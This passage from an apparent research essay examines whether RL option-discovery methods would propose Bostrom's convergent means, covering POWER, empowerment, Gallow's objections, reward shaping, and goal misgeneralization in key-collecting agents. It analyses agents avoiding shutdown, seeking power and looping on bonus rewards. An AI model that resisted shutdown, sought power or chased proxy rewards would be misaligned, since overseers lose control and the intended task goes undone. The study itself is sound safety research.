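Bottleneck methods can't propose avoiding shutdown as a subgoal, because they look for states the agent should reach, and avoiding shutdown is a condition it must maintain throughout a task. The shutdown state lies on no path between other states, so its betweenness is 0, and a method based on betweenness creates no option for reaching or avoiding it. Diverse density gives low scores to states that appear on failed attempts, so it would rarely choose the shutdown state, but a low score doesn't produce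 an option for avoiding that state.

Eigenoptions can even lead the agent into it. If the graph Laplacian includes the move into shutdown as an ordinary edge, the smoothest eigenvector that isn't flat has these heights:

| Shutdown | L2 | L1 | L3 | Door | R1 | R2, R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.47 | −0.17 | −0.78 | −1.00 |

The shutdown state has the vector's highest value because it is a dead end, far from the other room. The eigenoption that climbs this vector goes to L2 and then shuts the agent down, and its pseudo-reward would train it to do so from every state. An agent that explores by choosing options at random would run into this problem repeatedly.

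### Empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure of how much an agent can do from a given state. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv define it in *Empowerment* as the information capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensors. Their 2008 paper *Keep Your Options Open* describes it as the options available and visible to an organism. When moves are deterministic and the agent can tell all states apart, the n-step empowerment of a state is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps.

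In the seven-state world, an agent that is allowed to stay put can reach three states from the door in one step and all seven in two.

| Steps ahead | L1 | L3 | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 2.32 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Looking one step ahead favours L3, looking two steps ahead favours the door, and looking four steps ahead makes every state equal. Changing the number of steps has a similar effect to changing the discount factor in POWER.

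Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *On preferred states of agents*, compared empowerment with closeness centrality, which is higher for states with a shorter average distance to the others. They found a strong correlation in a simple grid world and in a scale-free graph, where a few nodes have very many connections. They also report that empowerment, which is calculated from only a few steps ahead, can in many cases predict closeness, which requires the whole graph. This could help option discovery by letting an agent estimate which states are central without a full map.

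Closeness and betweenness are different measures, though. The door ranks first on both in the seven-state world, but the middle of the long corridor has the highest betweenness and very little empowerment over a short horizon. An agent there can reach five states within two steps, while an agent at the back of a room can reach 11. The reported correlation therefore supports a link between empowerment and being near many places, but it isn't direct evidence that empowerment finds bottlenecks.

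Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment because empowerment requires choosing a horizon and counts the states an agent can reach without accounting for the rewards along the way. They give an example of two states with equal empowerment at every horizon. From one, the agent can choose an intermediate reward and a later reward independently, while from the other, the first choice limits the second.

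Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) use a similar measure in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They speculate that being able to reach many future states is one of the most general convergent subgoals, since it includes avoiding states with no exit and acquiring resources that certain actions require. They trained a helper agent to increase the number of states another agent could reach, without telling the helper what the other agent wanted. For an agent moving at random in a grid, the measure was generally higher in open areas than near walls and lowest in a dead end.

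In one test, the leading agent starts on one side of a door and its reward is on the other. The door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper has a reason to stand there because an open door lets the leader reach more states. Keeping the door open serves many goals in this example. An option that ends in the doorway can't represent the door staying open, and standing in the doorway is useful only on the way through.

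### Objections to the thesis

**Learned policies are rarely optimal.** Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs, while real-world agents usually have incomplete information and learn imperfect policies. They also say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. POWER can overstate what an agent with limited knowledge is able to do. For example, a policy that buys the winning lottery ticket exists, but a person who doesn't know the number has no real power to win.

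They suggest replacing the optimal policy in the formula with the best policy the agent knows. In their example, five final states are possible, but two are almost impossible to find because each requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, one that can reach the three easy states has 3/4, and one that knows everything has 5/6. This version suits option discovery well because it increases when the agent learns a better policy, such as a route to the door. Ordinary POWER doesn't change, because options add nothing to what an agent could do in principle.

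Turner (2022) gives a broader reply in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. He drops the assumption of optimality and extends the results to a wide range of decision procedures that he calls parametrically retargetable, which roughly means that changing their parameters can point them at different outcomes. He notes that useful AI training methods are often retargetable, and he proves that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. But the result is still about the share of parameter settings, and designers don't choose settings at random. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

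**An action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for most reward functions.** Turner and colleagues prove this with an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of the reward functions. The first action keeps an extra final state available but requires a detour, which is worthwhile only when that extra state is the best one.

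Gallow makes the same distinction between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. In the seven-state world, an agent at L1 whose goal is L2 needs one move. Visiting the door first would take four, so this agent has no reason to go there, even though the door is useful for other goals.

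**Random desires make only some of Bostrom's means more likely.** Gallow tests the thesis by imagining an agent with desires drawn at random. He assumes that no outcome is more desirable than another on average, that desires are as likely to fall above the average as below it by any given amount, and that learning how much the agent likes one outcome reveals nothing about how much it likes the others. For a single decision, he proves that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts.

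Some biases do appear when there are more options or several decisions in a row. He finds three:

- towards acts that leave less to chance
- towards keeping one's current desires, in many decisions
- towards choices that allow more choices later

He illustrates the last with a game in which the agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite, an agent that can plan ahead should wait on the first day nine times out of ten. The same reasoning led to the earlier result that shutdown is the best outcome for one reward function in eight.

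Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, resources, better reasoning or technology. His counterexample for survival is a version of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Random desires make the agent more likely to pull the trigger, because pulling it can lead to more choices.

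The counterexample shows that keeping options open can conflict with staying alive. The two don't conflict in the seven-state world because shutdown there is a dead end, so the results for that world don't settle whether they conflict elsewhere. How often they do depends on the decisions real agents face, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those decisions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly regard the exact strength of the convergence arguments as still under investigation.

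Goal-preservation may not be rational, although Gallow considers it the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to do something required by a goal it still has. If this is right, instrumental reasoning alone doesn't require an agent to protect its goals. The objection doesn't affect the results about shutdown, because an agent that no longer runs does fail to pursue the goal it had when it was switched off.

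### Bostrom's list and the discovery algorithms

Researchers have tested whether these algorithms speed up learning, but not whether they find Bostrom's means, so the entries in this table mostly follow from how each method scores states.

| Bostrom's means | Comparing successes with failures | Graph cuts and betweenness | Eigenoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | No. States on failed attempts score low, but the agent gets no option for avoiding them. | No. A shutdown state scores 0 on betweenness, and the agent gets no option for avoiding it. | No. An option may lead into a shutdown state. |
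| Goal-preservation | No. The states in these tests don't record the agent's own goal. | No, for the same reason. | No, for the same reason. |
| Cognitive enhancement | No. Learning options improves the agent's policies, but the method never proposes this as a subgoal. | No, for the same reason. | No, for the same reason. |
| Technological advancement | Possibly, if successful attempts share a step such as making a tool. | Possibly, if the change makes new places reachable, as turning on the light does in Playroom. | Possibly, if the change divides the agent's experience into before and after. |
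| Resource acquisition | Yes, for an item that every success requires, such as a key. | Yes for a key, if most tasks start without it. For coins, betweenness proposes a middling amount. | Yes for a key, as in Klissarov and Machado's maze. For coins, one option collects them all and another gets rid of them. |

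## Does an agent come to value a discovered subgoal for itself?

An agent should drop an instrumental goal when it stops being useful. A traveller who wants a ticket only to catch a train has no reason to want it once the trip is cancelled. Bottleneck methods train an agent to reach a bottleneck state, such as a doorway, by rewarding it for arriving there, so the agent might keep seeking doorways that no longer lead where it needs to go. This depends largely on whether the designer keeps the reward for arriving separate from the task's reward.

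### Three meanings of valuing a door

Saying that an agent values the door in the seven-state world could mean any of three things:

- The door lies on the way to reward, so the agent's value function gives it a high number.
- The go-to-the-door option earns a pseudo-reward at the door.
- The agent keeps going to the door when this no longer helps with the task, and gives up some of the task's reward to do so.

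An agent values the door for itself only if it keeps going there after the door stops being useful, even though this lowers its task reward. It can give the door a high value, and have an option with a pseudo-reward for reaching it, and still stop going there as soon as the door no longer helps.

Suppose the agent starts at L1 and the goal moves from R3 to L2, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and γ = 0.9 as before.

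| | Goal at R3 | Goal at L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task value of the door | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Task value of L1 | 0.729 | 1 |
| Value of L1 inside the option, from the pseudo-reward | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Best route from L1 | through the door | straight to L2 |

The door's task value is the same in both columns because the door is two moves from either goal. Moving from L1 to the door raises the agent's task value when the goal is at R3 and lowers it when the goal is at L2. The value inside the option is the same for both goals because the pseudo-reward doesn't depend on the goal.

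A high value for a state is therefore poor evidence that the agent will seek it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar mismatch between a trained network's value estimates and its behaviour. Their agent learned a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Its value estimates were highest just in front of the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent carried on through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. A test of what an agent values therefore has to examine its behaviour.

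### The moved-goal test

The test is to move the goal so that the door is off the route, and watch whether the agent still goes there.

In the seven-state world, going straight from L1 to L2 is worth 1. Taking the option to the door first delays the reward to the fourth move, so it is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. Once a top-level policy trained only on the task's reward has learned these new values, it does not choose the option. The option still leads to the door if something else starts it, so testing the option alone would lead to the wrong conclusion that the whole agent values the door.

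A detour just after the goal moves is weak evidence, because the agent may be using old estimates. When the goal was at R3, the option was worth 0.729 from L1 and a step to L2 was worth 0.9 × 0.729, or 0.656, so the agent still prefers the option when the goal moves. Suppose it then tries the step to L2 once and moves its estimate halfway towards the reward of 1 it receives. The estimate rises to 0.828, and the agent stops choosing the option. McGovern and Barto's agents did badly on a new task when they started with old values, but that reflects outdated estimates rather than attachment to the doorway. The test should therefore check whether the detours continue after the agent has had time to learn.

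Exploration also produces detours. If the agent chooses at random one time in ten, and has two moves and one option available at L1, it takes the option on about 3 percent of its decisions there, even after learning that the option is worse. An agent that can't tell where the new goal is may also have a good reason to look beyond the door.

The attempt should also end at the goal, because if the agent goes on to further tasks, a central position or a spare key may help with the next one. POWER measures this kind of usefulness, and an agent that seeks it still treats the door as a means.

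It can also be hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal or is confused. Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing how well the path fits an agent heading for a particular place, with occasional random moves, and how well it fits a device that reacts in a fixed way to whatever is directly in front of it. They tried this on paths they generated by rule in a 20-by-20 grid. When the goal had moved and the path still led efficiently to the old location, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. When the path wandered randomly from an unfamiliar start, the probability was 0.07. The method can show that an agent is heading for the old door, but not why, and Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

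### Adding the bonus to the task's reward

An agent can fail the test because of one change in the design. Suppose the designer adds a bonus b to the task's reward each time the agent enters the door, hoping to speed up exploration. The agent can now collect the bonus repeatedly by stepping from L3 to the door and back. It enters the door on its second move, its fourth, its sixth and so on, so circling for ever is worth

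0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74b

This is more than 1, the value of going straight to L2, once b exceeds about 0.21.

| Bonus per visit | Straight to L2 | One visit to the door, then L2 | Circling the door for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.729 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.474 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.947 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.954 | 1.184 |

Visiting once and then going to the goal is never the best choice, because a bonus large enough to justify one visit also justifies staying. The threshold is slightly lower, at 0.19, for an agent that begins at L3, next to the door. With a bonus of 0.2, the agent would go straight from L1 to L2, but it would circle forever if it slipped to L3 on the way.

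The more an agent cares about later rewards, the smaller the bonus needed to keep it from ever reaching the goal. The general threshold from L1 is (1 − γ²)/γ, which is about 0.02, or one fiftieth of the goal's reward, when γ is 0.99.

More training won't stop this agent from making a detour to the door, because reaching the door has become part of what it maximises. An agent that makes the detour because its value estimates are outdated will stop once it learns the new values.

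A fading bonus has a temporary effect. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit to the door. By the 28th visit the bonus is below 0.19, and an agent at L3 does better by going to L2.

Eigenoptions would cause the same problem if a designer added their pseudo-reward to the task's reward. The eigenoption that leads to the door earns 2.24 for moving from L3 to the door and loses 2.24 for moving back. The loss comes one move later, so discounting reduces it to 2.02, and each round trip gives a net gain. With this signal added to the task, repeating the round trip would be worth 2.65 from L1, while going straight to L2 would still be worth 1. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling avoid the problem by using the signal only to train the option.

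The bonus can also enter the reward without a designer adding it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an assistant that learns a person's preferences by watching their choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or may only want to be healthy. According to the paper, common methods don't separate what people want as a means from what they want as an end, and it gives an example in which confusing the two leads to highly undesirable outcomes.

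Suppose an assistant in the seven-state world mistakes a person's values for rewards and expects to collect each state's value on every visit. With the goal at R3, the person's value for R1 is 1, because the goal is one move away. The assistant would then expect to earn 1 on every move by going back and forth between R1 and R2 forever. It would stay near the goal, because being there is normally a good sign, and never finish the task.

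### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to give an agent extra reward to guide it, a practice called reward shaping. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that arbitrary additions may improve performance but don't guarantee the same best policy. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of addition is safe. The designer gives every state a number, Φ, called its potential, and the agent receives an extra reward for each move from s to s′:

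F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the door has a potential of b and every other state has a potential of 0. Entering the door now adds 0.9b to the agent's reward, and leaving it subtracts b. The loss comes one move later, so discounting reduces it to 0.9b. This cancels the gain, so the agent earns nothing extra by repeatedly entering and leaving the door.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Adding up the discounted extra rewards over T moves gives

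(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the potential is 0 where the task ends, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). On a path that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the sum is the same. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and can't change which policy is best.

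The theorem guarantees that no policy can raise its discounted total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual moves around a loop can still earn positive rewards, so it is inaccurate to say, as people sometimes do, that a loop earns no shaping reward.

Shaping can still help an agent learn. Suppose the goal is at R3 and the designer sets each state's potential to its task value, which is 0.729 for L1 and L2 and 0.81 for L3. A move from L1 to L3 then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729, or 0, and a move from L1 to L2 earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729, or about −0.07. The agent finds out immediately that going to L2 was a mistake, instead of waiting for the reward at R3.

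Suppose the goal moves to L2 and the designer forgets to update the potentials, apart from setting L2's to 0 because the task now ends there. Going straight to L2 is worth 1 − 0.729 = 0.271, and going through the door is worth 0.729 − 0.729 = 0. The difference is 0.271, the same as without shaping. The old potentials may slow the agent down while it learns, but they don't give it a lasting reason to visit the door.

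*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the guarantee requires a potential of 0 in every state where the task ends. Suppose the task can end at L2 or R3, each with a reward of 1. From L1, L2 is worth 1 and R3 is worth 0.729. If R3 keeps a potential of 0.5 when the task ends there, the shaping adds 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or 0.328. This raises the value of R3 to 1.057, so the agent goes to R3 instead of L2.

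Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the environment's transitions or rewards, the added reward must have this form, apart from rescaling the task's reward, to guarantee that the best policies won't change. A constant bonus for entering the door doesn't have this form, so the designer has to check whether it is harmless in a particular task, as it may be if the bonus is very small.

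Potential-based shaping therefore prevents one cause of an agent continuing to pursue a subgoal, a reward that it can collect without making progress. It does not guarantee that a neural network trained on the shaped reward will behave sensibly in situations not seen in training.

### Keeping the task's reward inside the option

An option trained only on a pseudo-reward, such as an eigenoption, can take a route to the door that loses task reward. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) instead give the option the task's ordinary reward while it runs, plus a stopping value that depends on the state in which it ends. The stopping value is the agent's estimate of that state's value for the task, with a more optimistic number replacing the part that depends on a chosen feature, such as being in the doorway.

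They illustrated this with a grid of two rooms. Reaching the goal, in the second room, gave a reward of 1, and the direct route from the start to the doorway crossed a field that gave a reward of −1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best route to the goal went round the field and had a value of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84. An option trained to take the shortest path to the doorway went through the field, while a reward-respecting option went round it. Planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with single moves. It was slower with the shortest-path option than with single moves, although it eventually found the best policy.

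The larger the optimistic number, the more strongly the option favours the doorway. With a value of 1, the option went round the field, and when it started close to the goal in the second room, it went to the goal instead of back to the doorway. With a value of 100, it took the shortest path through the field. With a value of 0.1, the option made planning fastest at first but slower later.

A reward-respecting option can adapt when the goal moves in the seven-state world. Suppose the option's stopping value at the door is 1 and the goal is at L2. From L1, stopping at the door after two moves is worth 0.9 and going to L2 is worth 1, so the option goes to L2. The option goes to the door only if the stopping value exceeds 1/0.9, about 1.11. The stopping value also can't cause endless circling, because the option ends on receiving it and the top-level policy never receives it.

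But the agent has to relearn such an option whenever the task's reward changes, so it is harder to reuse than the ordinary go-to-the-door option. Neither kind makes the agent value the door for itself if the top-level policy learns only from the task's reward.

### Agents that collected useless keys

The arguments above assume that the agent has learned accurate values. A neural network trained on a limited range of situations may have learned inaccurate values, and it can keep seeking a subgoal even though it never received a reward for reaching subgoals.

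Langosco and colleagues showed this with a maze of keys and chests, based on a 2019 proposal by Barnett. The agent picks up any key it touches, and opening a chest uses up one key. It is rewarded only for opening chests, so collecting a key is a bottleneck in the task.

During training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent, without further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show how many it is carrying.

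A simple rule such as "collect keys, and visit chests now and then" would have worked well in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned it partly because keys are a more frequent signal of progress than opened chests. The rule fails when the number of keys no longer limits the reward.

This behaviour is continued pursuit, because the agent kept seeking the subgoal when it no longer helped. But there are several limits on what the experiment shows about discovered subgoals:

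- No algorithm proposed keys as a subgoal. The agent had no options and received no pseudo-reward for keys, so the experiment doesn't test whether option discovery causes the problem.
- The agent didn't learn during the test. It might have stopped collecting extra keys after some experience in the new mazes.
- Langosco and colleagues report a lower average return in the new mazes but not how many extra keys the agent collected or how much reward each one cost.
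- They inferred the agent's aim from its behaviour, and acknowledge that other aims might explain the same behaviour.

The result still matters for bottleneck subgoals. The experiment rewarded only the task, so separating the pseudo-reward from the task's reward may not be enough to keep an agent from valuing a subgoal for itself.

### How many counterexamples does training need?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the keys-and-chests experiment in a new grid world and asked how often training must include cases where the proxy goal fails. A proxy goal leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. In both kinds the agent could open at most three chests, but it was penalised for collecting more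 keys than it needed only in the second.

The seven-state world shows why rare counterexamples may not remove a detour to the door. Suppose an agent always starts at L1, and the goal is at L2 in a fraction α of training attempts and at R3 in the others. A policy that always goes to the door first loses nothing when the goal is at R3 and 0.271 when it is at L2, so its average loss is 0.271α. If α is 1 percent, the loss is less than 0.003, and training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could leave the detour in place. The loss exceeds 0.01 only when α is above about 3.7 percent.

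Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the share of cases that distinguish the proxy goal from the true one is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy that training would accept pursues the proxy goal. The proof shows that this failure is possible, and they then tested experimentally whether it happens. With standard training on randomly generated mazes, the agent misgeneralised on keys and chests until about 10 percent of the mazes had surplus keys. In another maze, where a dish usually marked the location of some cheese, about 1 percent of distinguishing cases was enough to prevent this.

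They also tried to fix the problem by training on the agent's worst cases. A policy's regret is how far its score falls below that of the best possible policy. In the seven-state example, a trainer that looks for high regret would choose the L2 tasks, where the detour causes a regret of 0.271, instead of the R3 tasks, where it causes none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its score under the true goal is within the same margin of the best possible, whatever mix of cases it meets later.

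The practical methods mostly did better than standard training. They have to estimate the best possible score in each maze, and they usually use the highest score the agent has achieved there. This estimate is unreliable in keys and chests, because an agent is unlikely to achieve a high score by chance when there are few chests, so one of the more advanced methods did worse than standard training. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues supplied the exact best score, the same method stayed robust in all three of their environments, even when only one maze in 100,000 was a counterexample.

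Their fix assumes that the trainer can create the counterexamples and that the reward is correct in them. Counterexamples seem easier to create for bottlenecks than for proxies in general, because a bottleneck method has already identified the states to test. A trainer could generate tasks that start and end on the same side of each selected doorway, which would apply the moved-goal test during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't use discovered subgoals, however.

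A language model can also be drawn to objects it doesn't need. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in small grid worlds. When the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. But objects that resembled goals and had no function also systematically influenced its behaviour. The paper suggests that the model learned from its training text to associate objects such as keys with progress in games, and that this association can interfere with the task in the prompt. If so, the attraction comes from general associations rather than from a subgoal the agent found for itself.

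### Reward signals at subgoals in people

Researchers have also looked for pseudo-rewards in the human brain. When an outcome is better or worse than a person expected, activity in certain brain regions changes in proportion to the difference, called a reward prediction error. If people learn with options, they should also have prediction errors about subgoals.

*A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues, 2011) tested this with a video game in which a truck picks up a package and delivers it to a house. On some trials the package jumped to a new place. Many of these jumps changed the distance from the truck to the package but kept the total distance from the truck to the package to the house the same. Such a jump doesn't change how soon the player will deliver the package, so it should cause a prediction error about the subgoal but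 not about the goal.

They ran three brain-imaging experiments:

- Nine people played while electrodes recorded activity at the scalp. Jumps that moved the package further from the truck produced a negative signal like the one that follows an ordinary disappointment.
- In a scanner study with 30 people, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds to bad news, increased with the size of the predicted subgoal error.
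- In a smaller scanner study with 14 people, the package jumped closer to the truck. Activity increased in the right nucleus accumbens, which responds to better-than-expected rewards, but not in the left.

These results suggest that the brain tracks progress towards the package, but they could also mean that players found the pickup itself rewarding. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues therefore asked 22 other people to choose between two packages at the start of each delivery. The packages differed in their distance from the truck and in the length of the whole trip. If people valued the pickup for itself, they should sometimes have accepted a longer trip to reach a package sooner.

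The length of the whole trip strongly affected participants' choices, but the distance to the package had no detectable effect, even when the two trips were nearly the same length. A model with no reward for the package also fitted the choices better than one with such a reward, by a factor of 4.3 on average.

This experiment comes closer to the moved-goal test than the scanner results do, because people could have given something up to get the subgoal and chose not to. But every delivery still needed a package, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do if the package became irrelevant. It shows that a signal can occur at a subgoal without making people choose the subgoal over the goal.

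In 2013, Diuk and colleagues looked for signals at the two levels using a gambling task with smaller choices nested inside larger ones. The review *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* cites both studies as support for prediction errors at the goal and subgoal levels. The evidence from the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, is less secure because Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues could not replicate their earlier finding there in a 2019 study.

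Other evidence suggests that subgoals can sometimes influence people's choices. In *The contribution of striatal pseudo-reward prediction errors to value-based decision-making*, Mas-Herrero, Sescousse and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose between two keys, each for its own kind of locked box. The first key worked 70 percent of the time, and its boxes held money 30 percent of the time. For the second key, these percentages were reversed. Both keys therefore paid €0.25 on 21 percent of trials.

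During the task, people came to prefer the key that opened more boxes. The preference was stronger in people whose striatum responded more to unlocking a box relative to money. Twenty people were scanned, and 19 took part in a separate behavioural study.

The preference cost them nothing, so this experiment doesn't test whether people would give up money to open more boxes. It would if the first key's boxes held money only 25 percent of the time. The first key would then pay out on 17.5 percent of trials instead of 21 percent, and a person who kept choosing it would lose a little under one cent per trial on average.

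People might also prefer the first key without valuing unlocking for itself, if they partly confused the two kinds of box and learned one value for any open box. If they used both keys equally often, an open box would seem to hold money 42 percent of the time, so the first key would seem to pay out on 29 percent of trials and the second on only 13 percent. Someone who cared only about money would then prefer the first key. The participants in the delivery game could see all the distances on the screen, which left less room for this kind of error and may explain why the two studies disagree.

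### What studies of discovered options have measured

None of the option-discovery studies described so far reports how often an agent went to a discovered subgoal after the goal moved and that subgoal became useless. Several changed the goal but measured something else.

McGovern and Barto moved the goal to another corner of the same room, so the doorway was still on the route. Şimşek and Barto used random starts and goals, so the doorway was no help on many attempts, but they measured steps, not visits to the doorway. An agent that went there every time would probably have lost much of the advantage its options gave it, though detours on short trips might not show up in the average. Klissarov and Machado's agent recovered quickly after the start and goal moved, which suggests that its options didn't stop it from adapting, but doesn't show whether it went back to places that had stopped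 being useful.

The design of these agents gives some reason to expect them to pass. In Wayfarer, for example, the main network learns only from the game's score, and its preference for options faded in familiar rooms, which is consistent with using them as a means. But the main network, like the key-collecting agent, was trained on a limited range of situations, and Lintunen and Machado observed the fading while the game's rewards stayed in the same places.
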